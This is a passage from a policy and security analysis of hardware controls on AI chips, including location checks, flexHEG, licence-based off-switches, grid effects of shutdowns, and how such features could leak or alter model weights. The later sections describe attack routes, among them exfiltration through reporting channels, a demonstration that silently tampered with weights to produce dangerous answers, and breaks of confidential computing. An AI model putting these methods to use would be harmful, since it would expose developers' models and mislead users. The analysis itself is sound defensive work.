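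A stolen registry could show who owns AI chips, where they keep them, and how many are at each site. The chip counts might matter more than the addresses, since large data centres are hard to hide. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to spot large clusters that might be training AI models, and even to roughly estimate a model's size. A foreign intelligence service could do the same with a stolen copy. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power use, which might show how heavily the chips at each site were being used.

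Verifiers may want to add still more to these records. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and a location ping would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a verifier would have to record who used the chips, which would make the records more valuable to steal.

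In reply to fears of surveillance, CAIS Action Fund says that under the Act, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would limit what the government sees, but a thief could attack the company instead. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but owners would then depend on that organisation's security as well. IAPS estimated that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which would leave little money for defending its records against a hostile state.

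Some of the most sensitive sites could avoid pings. The March text that Rehman quotes covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries, and it lets the Commerce Department accept on-site audits instead of pings. CAIS Action Fund says this option would protect air-gapped data centres. An auditor would still need a record of what should be at the site, but could keep it offline. The objection is therefore weak against the ping and much stronger against a central registry.

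### Access to the chip's internal state

The only thing a location check needs from the chip is a signature. A licence for a set quantity of computing also needs a count of the work done, and an adjustable limit needs control over the chip's speed or its links to other chips. Today's GPUs already have firmware that measures and manages such things, but no outside authority sets its rules.

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which requires wider access than any other proposal. It is meant to let countries check and enforce agreements on AI without having to trust one another. Each accelerator would sit in a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure with a "secure" processor. All the accelerator's traffic would pass through the secure processor, which could read, block or encrypt it. The secure processor could also read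 some of the accelerator's internal state. Its firmware could, for example, limit the size of training runs or require a licence for large computations.

Petrie and colleagues concede that a second processor will "inevitably add complexity and thus create some additional attack surface", and that this one may look especially worrying because it is designed to have such extensive access. An attacker who took control of it might read or alter any data that passed through it, including model weights, or stop the accelerator.

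Petrie and colleagues would address this by making the processor as simple as possible, basing it on a well-vetted design, and testing and verifying its firmware extremely thoroughly. They would publish the whole design so that anyone could look for flaws, and use compulsory updates to fix any that were found. The processor would not need to contact a server, so owners could keep their chips on an isolated network, bring in occasional firmware updates and perhaps licence keys, and send out signed statements when necessary. They add that the design would improve security in some ways. The enclosure would block many physical attacks, and the processor could encrypt traffic between chips and release model weights only in encrypted form.

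The isolated network is the strongest part of this answer because it removes the permanent channel that a ping needs and prevents a remote attacker from sending messages to the chip. But updates would still have to get in. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block the chip unless it received new firmware regularly, for example every three months. Each update would replace the most privileged code in the system, so an attacker who corrupted one could reach even isolated chips. Requiring several parties to sign each update reduces this danger, but they could all still approve an update that contains an honest mistake.

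The claim that the design is simple is less convincing. The processor's hardware may be simple, but its firmware would have to interpret what the accelerator was doing. Petrie and colleagues want the firmware to track how much computing went into a model, run tests on models during training, and detect suspicious instructions. They admit that fully automatic enforcement would be a considerable software challenge, because the rules would have to handle any future workload. Their simplest rule, a cap on how many chips can work together at high speed, needs much less code, so the claim is more convincing for that rule.

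Publishing the design would help outsiders find flaws, although OpenBMC's critical flaws show that open code can still contain serious ones. Thorough testing is still only planned. The proposal mentions a prototype costing less than $5,000 a unit, but it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. A fuller version of the proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. Its design keeps the circuit that responds to tampering, which can optionally destroy the chip, separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

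The claimed security benefits are real, but most do not depend on the control feature. A chip maker could add a sealed enclosure and stronger encryption while still letting the owner set the rules. Those benefits therefore do little to offset the risk of giving an outside party control.

### A feature that the owner cannot remove

If a control feature is built to resist smugglers, the chip's owner cannot switch it off, even if it has a flaw. Some existing parts have the same limitation: owners cannot remove a GPU's root of trust or replace Nvidia's firmware with their own. But they can decline to use attestation, and they can disconnect a vulnerable management controller from the network the day they learn of a flaw.

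Even a feature that only reports information can make disconnecting harder. IAPS says regulators should be suspicious of chips that stop reporting their location. An owner who turned off a vulnerable location agent would look the same to regulators as a smuggler, so the owner might leave it running.

Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds works through the terms of sale. The company has not said when the rule will take effect or what will happen to operators who refuse, according to Voltgrid News. Fleet Intelligence is still software that an operator can uninstall in an emergency. Under FlexHEG, by contrast, a chip that missed a required update could stop working. This would fix the slow patching that leaves so many management controllers vulnerable, but only by forcing owners to update by a deadline.

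Owners also have trouble inspecting control features that they cannot remove. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to the announcement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which it said would give hackers a way in (*Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, Export Compliance Daily, 2025). No public evidence contradicts Nvidia, but customers cannot easily confirm its statement because it does not publish its GPU firmware's source code.

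### What each kind of feature needs

The table assumes the simplest workable version of each feature. The reporting column describes a ping-based location check.

| Part | Reporting | Licence | Adjustable limit | Remote disable command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that reads outside messages | Reads a random number | Reads an identity and a date or quantity | Reads a new setting | Reads an order to stop |
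| Secret identity key in the chip | Needed | Not essential; an identity number may do | Not essential | Not essential |
| Authority's signing key | Not needed to control the chip | Needed, with frequent use | Needed when the limit changes | Needed, with rare use |
| Channel | Live and fast | Regular deliveries, possibly by hand | Occasional deliveries | Open whenever a command might come |
| Access inside the chip | Only a signature | A clock or a count of work, and the power to stop the chip | Control of speed or links | The power to stop the chip |
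| Records held outside | Intended and measured locations | Licences and the chips they cover | Limits and the chips they cover | Chip identities, if commands target single chips |
| Owner unable to remove it | Not essential, since silence raises an alarm | Essential | Essential | Essential |

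## How a disabling feature could shut down chips and the services that depend on them

To shut down chips that obey a remote disable command, an attacker has to get a message through to them. Chips with a dead-man's switch stop working when they no longer receive messages, so an attacker has to block those messages.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. He placed off-switches and remote disablement among those that still need research, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. Assessments of the danger must therefore rely on designs and calculations, except for effects on the power grid, which has already lost large data-centre loads for other reasons.

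### A forged order or a missing licence

A chip that can be disabled by command runs until it receives a signed order to stop. It can check that the signature was made with the right key, but not who used the key. Anyone who copies the signing key can therefore stop every chip that the order reaches. The design is fail-open, meaning that chips keep working if the control feature breaks or loses contact with the authority that issues the orders, for example because the authority's computers break down.

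A dead-man's switch is fail-closed, which means that chips stop when contact fails. It has no stop message to forge, so a thief who copies the key can only issue licences that let chips run without permission. This undermines the government's policy but does no harm to lawful owners. They are at risk if they stop receiving licences. An attacker who destroys the keys, disables the licence service or cuts the network that carries its messages will stop every chip that depends on the service once the existing licences run out.

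| Event | Remote disable command | Dead-man's switch |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the signing key | The thief can stop every chip that receives a forged order | The thief can run chips without permission but cannot stop any |
| An attacker destroys every copy of the key | Chips keep running, and nobody can order them to stop | Every chip stops when its licence runs out |
| The authority's service or network fails | Chips keep running | Chips stop as their licences run out |
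| An intruder controls the authority's decisions | The intruder can order chosen chips to stop | The intruder can refuse to renew chosen chips |

The last row matters most for the more ambitious schemes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using licence renewals as a "pause button" for AI development. Renewals could be approved automatically in normal times, but governments or an international body could refuse them in a crisis, which would halt chips already in use. The proposal lists forged licences as a key risk. Those are a problem for the enforcer, while a lawful owner has more to fear from an intruder in the approval system, who could stop everyone's chips. A chip cannot distinguish a malicious refusal from a lawful one, because it receives no licence in either case.

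Governments still have a good reason to prefer the dead-man's switch to a disable command. In their flexHEG paper, Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. The owner could block an order to stop, whereas blocking licences would only make the chip stop sooner. A disable command therefore works worst against smugglers, its intended target, who will block it if they expect it. Honest owners who leave the channel open would still receive any forged order an attacker sends.

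When a chip's licence expires, the chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists this option, and according to Ansari, RAND's offline licensing scheme would cut a GPU to 1 per cent of its performance. At that speed, an hour's work would take more than four days. An operator might save a half-finished job, but a service with customers waiting would in practice be down.

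### Petrie's embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design for a dead-man's switch in the chip itself. The design would scatter thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each accelerator. Each block would perform a simple but essential task, such as addition or routing data, only with permission. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of a chip the size of an H100.

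The blocks would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a "usage allowance" of zero, so the chip cannot compute.
2. Each block generates a long random number that it will use only once. The chip sends these numbers to the licensing authority, probably through the owner's computers.
3. The authority signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key wired permanently into the silicon. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
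5. Every operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

The one-time numbers prevent an owner from reusing an old licence. The large number of blocks protects against tampering, since someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

That redundancy gives no protection against someone who wants to stop the chip. Petrie points out that a fault in any part of a chip makes the whole computation faulty, so an attacker would not have to deprive every block of its licence. The blocks also communicate with the outside through a single controller on the chip, which collects the numbers and hands out the licences. Petrie sets looser security requirements for this controller because the blocks trust nothing outside themselves. This reasoning holds for forged licences, which malicious code on the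 controller could not create, but it overlooks that such code could discard real ones.

Petrie recognises the danger but does not analyse an adversary who wants to stop somebody else's chips. His main security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, which he puts at 10,000 or more. He adds that the system must also prevent anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work, secretly extract data or manipulate computations. But both adversaries he analyses are trying to unlock chips. One is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and the other is a state that possesses the chips.

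Petrie deals with that aim mainly in two entries in a short table of attacks on the outside systems. The first covers key deletion. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips "would be permanently disabled", because the public key is part of the silicon and the authority could not tell existing chips to accept a new one. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, tamper-resistant machines to hold the keys, and strict physical access controls.

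Keeping more backups of a key makes it harder to delete but easier to steal. Owners lose nothing directly if a key is stolen but lose all their chips if it is destroyed, so they would want many copies, while a government worried about smuggling would want few. Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the effect of a theft, and this would limit the effect of a deletion too.

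Network disruption can also cut chips off from the licence service. Petrie proposes making licences last long enough, "e.g., days", for the authority to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. Hand delivery is fairly practical because each chip's one-time numbers take up only about 10 kilobytes, so those for 100,000 chips would fit in a gigabyte. But restoring contact helps chip owners only if the attack has not stopped the authority from signing licences.

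Signing would also be a large operation. To estimate the chance of a repeated number, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authority would then have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. With that workload, the authority could hardly keep its signing keys offline, and its computers would have to run almost without interruption.

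Petrie describes other kinds of block that could work alongside the main one. One kind, which uses no random numbers, counts the licences it has used by permanently altering one memory bit for each. He calculates that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years, which would use about 1,825. But the allowance returns to zero at every power-on, so each additional restart would also need a licence, and only about 175 bits would be left for restarts. Once all 2,000 bits were used, the block could never accept another licence.

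Petrie favours mixing several kinds of block in one chip, so that a single weakness could not unlock it. But this makes the chip less reliable, since it needs every kind to keep working. He accepts that flaws in the blocks could stop lawful use, and expects chip makers to control this with the techniques they already use for other components. That is reasonable for ordinary design errors, but a maker can't fix an error in silicon with an update, as it can with firmware.

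### How many chips an outage would stop

An outage of the licence service would not stop every chip at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose that licences last 14 days, their expiry dates are spread evenly, and the service is down for 10 days.

If chips renew only when their licences expire, each licence will have anywhere from 0 to 14 days left when the outage begins. Chips with less than 10 days left, which make up 10/14 of the total (71 per cent), will stop before the service returns.

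If chips renew 14-day licences after seven days, every chip has between 7 and 14 days left when an outage begins. A 10-day outage will stop only those with fewer than 10 days left, which is 3/7 of them, or 43 per cent. In general, if a licence lasts *L* days, chips renew when *r* days remain, and the outage lasts *D* days, the share that stops is (*D* − *r*)/(*L* − *r*) for *D* between *r* and *L*. An outage shorter than *r* days stops no chips, and one longer than *L* days stops them all.

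| Length of outage | Renewal at expiry | Renewal at half-life | Renewal every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 days | 71% | 43% | 0% |
| 13 days | 93% | 86% | 0% |
| 14 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Early renewal gives more time, but it does not change the last row. Ten days would be a long interruption for a well-run internet service, but it seems more plausible after an attack, when the authority might have to rebuild its signing computers and make sure no intruder remained.

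Restarts would put more chips out of action. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses any remaining allowance and cannot run again until it receives a new licence. Maintenance, a crash, a local power failure or an intruder in the server's management controller could all cut a chip's power. If one chip in ten loses power during the ten days, regardless of its expiry date, the share of chips out of action by the end rises from 71 to 74 per cent with renewal at expiry, from 43 to 49 per cent with renewal at half-life, and from zero to 10 per cent with daily renewal. Operators would probably postpone every restart they could, including those needed to install security updates.

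The percentages also understate the effect on large jobs, which usually run on many chips at once. If 43 per cent of all chips stopped, and the chips in each eight-accelerator server had unrelated renewal dates, only about 1 per cent of servers would still have all eight running. An operator could avoid this by renewing all the chips in a server or cluster together. About 57 per cent of servers would then keep all their chips running, but the others would stop in large groups.

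Petrie's allowance counts operations instead of days, which would give operators some control over how long it lasts. An idle chip does not use up its allowance, so an operator who knew that the service was down could leave less important chips idle but switched on, and save their allowances for later. Chips working harder than expected would run out early.

The disruption would continue after the service came back. In the half-life example, every chip that used the service would by then be due for renewal. A service built only for its normal workload handles one-seventh of the chips each day, so it would need a week to renew them all. The authority would have to choose whose chips to renew first, unless it had paid for spare capacity that it almost never used.

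### Cloud customers, hospitals and other users

The company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. Anthropic sells access to its models to other businesses. If the chips at such a site stopped working, the outage would quickly affect companies that have no contract with the owner and no say in how it manages its licences.

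The losses from a shutdown would depend on how a customer uses the chips. A company training a model normally saves its progress at intervals, so it would lose time and rental fees but could resume from the last saved copy once the chips were running again. A company that uses the chips to answer users' requests as they arrive would have its service down for as long as the chips were off.

Cloud companies usually protect such services by running copies in more than one data centre, so that a fire or broken cable at one site doesn't stop the others. But if the chips at every site need licences from the same authority, a failure in its licensing service could stop all the copies. To guard against that, a customer would need a spare copy on chips outside the scheme.

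Moving work to data centres that are still running may be difficult for customers in some countries. If a disabling scheme left out chips inside the United States, as the Chip Security Act does, American data centres could provide the spare capacity. But some countries require certain data to stay within their borders, so a hospital there might have no lawful way to send its patients' records abroad. The June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives directs the Secretary of Commerce to clarify how its rules would work in places with such laws.

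Nvidia has put the most emphasis on the danger to hospitals and other essential services. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company says its GPUs are embedded in CT scanners and MRI machines, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic management, self-driving cars, supercomputers, television broadcasting, casino machines and game consoles. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

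Most of that list falls outside the June amendment, which does not require a kill switch even in the chips it covers. The amendment applies to chips in certain export-control categories, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items, if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes other products that merely contain such a chip, so on a natural reading it leaves out a CT scanner with a data-centre GPU inside. Cars, casino machines and game consoles are also outside it. A supercomputer abroad that uses data-centre GPUs would normally be covered. Radar, traffic and broadcasting systems may or may not be covered, depending on whether they run on servers in a data centre or on specialised equipment.

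Nvidia was arguing against kill switches in general, not specifically against the U.S. Congress bill of May 2025, which defined the chips it covered by export category and left room for a kill switch. Even so, Nvidia's list covers the uses for which it sells GPUs, not those for which anyone has proposed a disabling feature. Petrie's off-switch and the flexHEG proposal are both for AI accelerators. They would reach a scanner only if a chip maker used the same silicon, including its security blocks, in scanners and AI accelerators.

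The more realistic danger to a hospital is losing software it rents. Its scanner would still produce images, but a service that analyses them in a distant data centre could stop. Staff might be able to read the images themselves, though more slowly, as they would after any other failure of the service.

The licensing authority could not easily exempt a hospital from a shutdown, because it licenses chips rather than their users. A rented chip may work for a hospital in the morning and an advertising company in the afternoon. To protect essential users, the authority would have to ask cloud companies to set aside particular chips for them, which wastes capacity, or keep records of who was using which chips, which creates more sensitive data for someone to steal.

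### What would happen to the power grid

When a large consumer suddenly stops drawing electricity, power stations briefly produce more than the remaining consumers use. The surplus speeds up the generators and raises the frequency of the current above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Large enough rises can damage equipment or cause other consumers to disconnect. Mark Lauby, chief engineer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, has described sudden drops in demand of 1.5 and 1.8 gigawatts in northern Virginia. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* includes a quote comparing a drop that size to a large nuclear plant starting up "immediately and unexpectedly".

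NERC's *Incident Review* examines the first of those events. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, causing six brief faults in 82 seconds. The line's protection worked properly, but data centres in the area reacted to the voltage dips by switching to backup power. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, all of it from data centres and disconnected by their own equipment.

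Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 1.07 times its nominal level, and operators had to disconnect some equipment that normally supports voltage. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours, mainly because some data centres count disturbances and, after several, remain on backup power until staff reconnect them. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage rose enough to put reliability at risk, but warned that the danger would grow with the size of the loads.

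A much larger loss followed two years later. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service, according to PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the surrounding region. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected, which raised the voltage and caused others drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of about 3,800 MW and the largest of its kind that PJM had experienced. Voltage and frequency swung widely, but operators brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the standard allows.

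In these events the computers kept working. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* explains that a switch to backup power is a success from inside the building, and the disruption is visible only on the grid. If a disabling feature stopped the chips, their users would lose the service, but the data centre would stay connected to the grid and still draw some power for cooling, idle chips and other equipment. The grid would therefore lose less than the site's full demand.

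The largest sites now draw so much power that losing even part of one's load would matter. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, the largest, can draw about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and Stargate Abilene with 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. If all the computing equipment at New Carlisle stopped drawing power at once, the loss would be about two-thirds of the July 2024 loss and little more than a quarter of the July 2026 loss, both of which grid operators handled.

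The speed of a shutdown matters as much as the number of chips involved. A dead-man's switch with evenly spread expiry dates would shut a site down slowly. With 14-day licences that chips renew only at expiry, a 1,037 MW site would lose about 74 MW a day, or roughly 3 MW an hour, which a grid operator would hardly notice. A disable command could stop the whole site in moments, as could licences that all expired together, an arrangement operators might choose to keep their servers intact. The secondary disconnections of July 2026 suggest that a sudden stop at one large site might also push nearby data centres onto backup power.

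Even so, a blackout is unlikely in the United States because the grids that serve the largest sites are big. A loss of 1,000 MW is about 1 per cent of the demand that PJM was serving before the July 2026 event, but it would be 10 per cent of demand on a 10,000 MW grid, which would have much more trouble absorbing it. A disabling scheme that covered only chips abroad would put the risk on other countries, some of which have small grids.

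New rules for data centres would only partly help. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM expects that in 2027 data centres will also be required to stay connected through minor disturbances. Those requirements deal with data centres that disconnect too readily when the voltage changes. A data centre could meet them all and still stop drawing power because its chips had run out of licences.

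Standards for reconnection would be more useful. NERC warns that an uncontrolled return of large loads can unbalance the grid again, and advises operators to agree in advance on how fast those loads may return. After a licence service outage, thousands of chips could become usable within minutes of one another, and their owners would all have reason to start them immediately.

A long blackout could also leave chips disabled after the power returned. If it outlasted the backup supplies at a group of data centres, every chip there with Petrie's off-switch would lose its allowance. The chips would all need new licences before they could do any work, and the blackout might have damaged the network used to deliver those licences.

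## How a control feature could expose model weights and other sensitive data

An attacker who compromises a control feature could copy or alter the data that the chips are processing while leaving them running, which the owner would be less likely to notice than a shutdown. The most valuable target is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Users' prompts and developers' training data can also be highly sensitive.

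### Where the data sits while a chip works

When an operator starts a model, the server reads the weights from storage into its main memory and copies them to the memory beside the GPU. They stay there while the model is in service. The operator can encrypt the weights on the disk and on the network, but the GPU's arithmetic circuits work only on unencrypted numbers, so the server or the chip has to decrypt the weights first.

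Prompts take the same path. The GPU also keeps intermediate results for each conversation so it does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. During training, small batches of data pass through the chips while the weights keep changing, and the chips send each other corrections over fast links.

Large models don't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them. An intruder who got into one chip would get only part of the model. But chips of the same type usually run the same firmware, so a flaw that lets an intruder into one will probably let them into the others.

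Most control features have no need to see any of this:

| Feature | What it has to read | Need for weights, prompts or training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | A random number from outside and the chip's identity key | None |
| Licence for a period | A licence and a clock | None |
| Licence for a quantity of computing | A licence and a count of operations | None, though the count itself is revealing |
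| Cap on links between chips | How much data passes, and to which chips | None |
| Workload verification | Activity counters in a simple version, weights and training data in a strict one | From none to nearly all |

Workload verification, which checks what a chip is computing, could expose model weights and training data. A simple version might record how busy the arithmetic circuits are and how much the chips communicate, which could help distinguish training from answering users, but a developer could disguise one as the other. A stricter verifier might take a fingerprint of the weights every few hours, then have someone repeat part of the training and check whether the fingerprints match. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing, but whoever repeats the training needs the actual weights and data.

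A feature's code may also have access to more data than the feature needs. If a chip maker runs a location check on a processor that can read all of the GPU's memory, a flaw in the check could expose the model weights, even though the check never uses them. The last column of the table is therefore accurate only if the maker separates the feature from everything else on the chip.

### A compromised monitor

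To steal data through a monitor on the chip, an attacker must first control the monitor's code. This requires a flaw in how the monitor handles messages, the key that signs its firmware, or an accomplice at the organisation that writes the firmware. The attacker can then read only the data that the monitor's wiring gives it access to. A monitor connected only to activity counters can reveal only the counters, whatever code it runs.

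The flexHEG proposal is an extreme case because an intruder in its secure processor could see the model's weights as they loaded, prompts as they arrived and answers as they left, all without breaking into the server's operating system.

The GPUBreach attack on a workstation card showed that attackers can copy weights without a control feature. That attack used Rowhammer, which depends on physical weaknesses that differ from card to card. But attackers should be able to exploit a flaw in a monitor's firmware in the same way on every chip that runs it. They would still have to get the stolen data out of the building.

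### A reporting channel out of an isolated network

Developers can protect valuable model weights by keeping them on a network with few outside connections and limiting how fast data can leave. A control feature that reports to an outside server needs an exception to those rules. To exploit the exception, an attacker needs code inside the network that can access the weights and write data into the reports. The attacker must also collect the reports after they leave the network. If the firewall allows the reports to go only to the control feature's server, the attacker must control that server or a point on the route to it.

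How quickly a control feature could leak model weights depends heavily on the size of its messages. A signed reply to a location check might be about 100 bytes long. Even if every byte were stolen data, a 1,000-gigabyte model would take 10 billion replies, and 10,000 chips answering once an hour would need about 114 years to send them. A monitoring service that sends longer and more varied reports could leak the model much faster. It would take about three months at one megabit per second, and less than a day at 100 megabits per second.

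Limiting the size of messages protects small secrets less well than large ones. A modern encryption key is commonly 32 bytes long and would fit into a single reply. An attacker who had already copied the encrypted weights from a backup would need only the key from inside the network to decrypt them.

Licensing also creates a channel for leaking data, even when staff carry the licences by hand. Petrie's off-switch would send out roughly a gigabyte of random numbers for every 100,000 chips. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a guard who inspected the file could not recognise stolen data in it. An intruder would have to add the stolen data to the real numbers rather than replace them, because chips whose numbers were missing would receive no usable licences. A strict limit on the file's size would therefore block most of the leak.

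### Usage records

An attacker can steal usage records without access to a chip or the developer's network. They need only a login to the database where a chip maker, authority or contractor keeps the records, or help from an employee who has one. The records contain no weights or prompts, but they can reveal a good deal about what a developer is training.

Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate the computing needed for a training run, *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of weights, and *D* the amount of training text in tokens (words or fragments of words). Suppose stolen records show 10,000 H100s working on one job for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that, for a total of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the developer used 20 tokens per weight, a ratio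 that was once standard, the model has about 410 billion weights and its training text about 8 trillion tokens.

This estimate of the model's size is rough. Assuming 200 training tokens per weight, the same records would imply a model of about 130 billion weights, and many models use only some of their weights on each token, which makes the estimate even less certain. But a rival would also learn when the training run started and ended, and could guess from that when a new product was coming.

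More detailed measurements can reveal more than their designers expect. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each query to a few specialised parts of the model. NC State (2025) describes an attack called GATEBLEED that used the hardware's behaviour to work out which experts had answered a user's query, which reveals something about the query. The attacker needed no physical access to the server. The researchers found about a dozen such weaknesses in widely used AI software. They worked on accelerator circuits inside a central processor, not on a GPU, and they call the work a proof of concept. Still, it is a reason not to assume that activity counters are harmless just because they contain no data. A scheme that collected fine-grained counters from every chip would be storing measurements that could be used for this kind of inference.

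### Altering a model instead of copying it

Changing a model is in some respects easier than stealing it, because the attacker does not have to move anything large out of the network and may need to alter only a small part of the weights. In the Toronto group's first attack on GPU memory, flipping one bit in a weight could sharply reduce a model's accuracy, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Users would probably notice such a large drop. A change that affects answers on only one subject is much harder to detect, but it is also harder to make, because the attacker has to know which weights to alter.

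CNN reported on an attack of this subtler kind in October 2026 (Lyngaas, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The underlying paper is Eclypsium's *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*. Nvidia was a partner in the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

The researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care. Such an attack takes less than a minute and the user sees no sign of it, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. The harm could be harder to notice in models that write software. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the paper's warning that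 a small change could bias a model towards "generating a specific insecure pattern" in the code it writes.

In the demonstration, the attacker needs access to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) or to its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, and certain protections have to be off (Kalaycı, *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, 2026). From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The BMC and DPU are ordinary parts of an AI server, and the demonstration did not involve a control feature. Geller reports that the host machine running the model is the easiest target.

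Nvidia's spokesperson responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium's result is consistent with this, because it depended on some protections being off. The answer is less reassuring the more often operators leave these protections off, and one of them, the IOMMU, is off by default in the BIOS. Two independent hardware-security experts consulted by CNN found the work credible.

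The attack can get past operators' usual checks on a model's files, which happen before or during loading. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the paper's explanation that a "sufficiently privileged component" can change the weights in memory after those checks. A monitor able to write to the accelerator's memory would be another such component. If the hardware gave the monitor read-only access, it could still leak the weights, but an intruder could not use it to change them. Designers therefore have a strong reason to withhold write access. No feature in the table above needs it, though a feature that enforces limits does need some way to slow or stop the chip.

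### Confidential computing

Interest in protecting weights in hardware predates this research. In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect weights from attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. It catalogued 38 kinds of attack, defined five levels of security, and argued that developers had to start investing at once. Its recommendations included confidential computing. A follow-up, RAND (2026), extends the framework from weights to algorithms, which a thief could use to build a comparable model without copying the original.

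Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the processor protects even from the server's administrator. According to the university page for *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues, 2025), a study of how such protection fails, cloud customers upload their data to machines they do not control, and a TEE is meant to give them privacy and correct results. Intel's version for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia has offered a confidential computing mode for GPUs since the H100.

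A developer who wants to run a secret model in someone else's data centre would proceed roughly like this:

1. The server starts a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the central processor encrypts.
2. The GPU closes its memory to outside access. It agrees on a key with the virtual machine, so that whoever controls the rest of the server cannot read the data passing between them.
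3. The central processor and the GPU each produce a signed attestation. A verification service, such as the one NVIDIA runs, compares both with a list of known-good values.
4. If everything matches, the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights, and the virtual machine loads the model.

The attestation typically happens once, at start-up, according to Nvidia. It would not detect a change made later, which is the weakness Eclypsium describes. But the encryption and access rules stay in force after the check and are meant to stop a BMC or DPU from accessing the protected memory.

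Confidential computing and attestation would not necessarily stop a control feature from exposing model weights. Confidential computing blocks access from outside a boundary around the processor, the GPU and the protected program, but a monitor that reads the GPU's internal state is already inside that boundary. If attestation covers the monitor's firmware, the developer could refuse to release the decryption key to a chip running an unfamiliar version. This would not protect against an undiscovered flaw in the approved version, and the developer may have little choice about which version to accept if the law requires a particular one.

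### How attackers have broken confidential computing

Researchers have defeated these protections repeatedly. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, in 2023, as the first software-only attack to break SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In 2024, HyperTheft extracted a model's weights from a protected environment by using changes in its encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an unsuitable method to check the signatures on microcode, the lowest-level instructions in the chip, so an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode. AMD fixed the flaw, but it matters to anyone designing a control feature because such features rely on signature checks more than anything else, and a very experienced chip maker had got them wrong.

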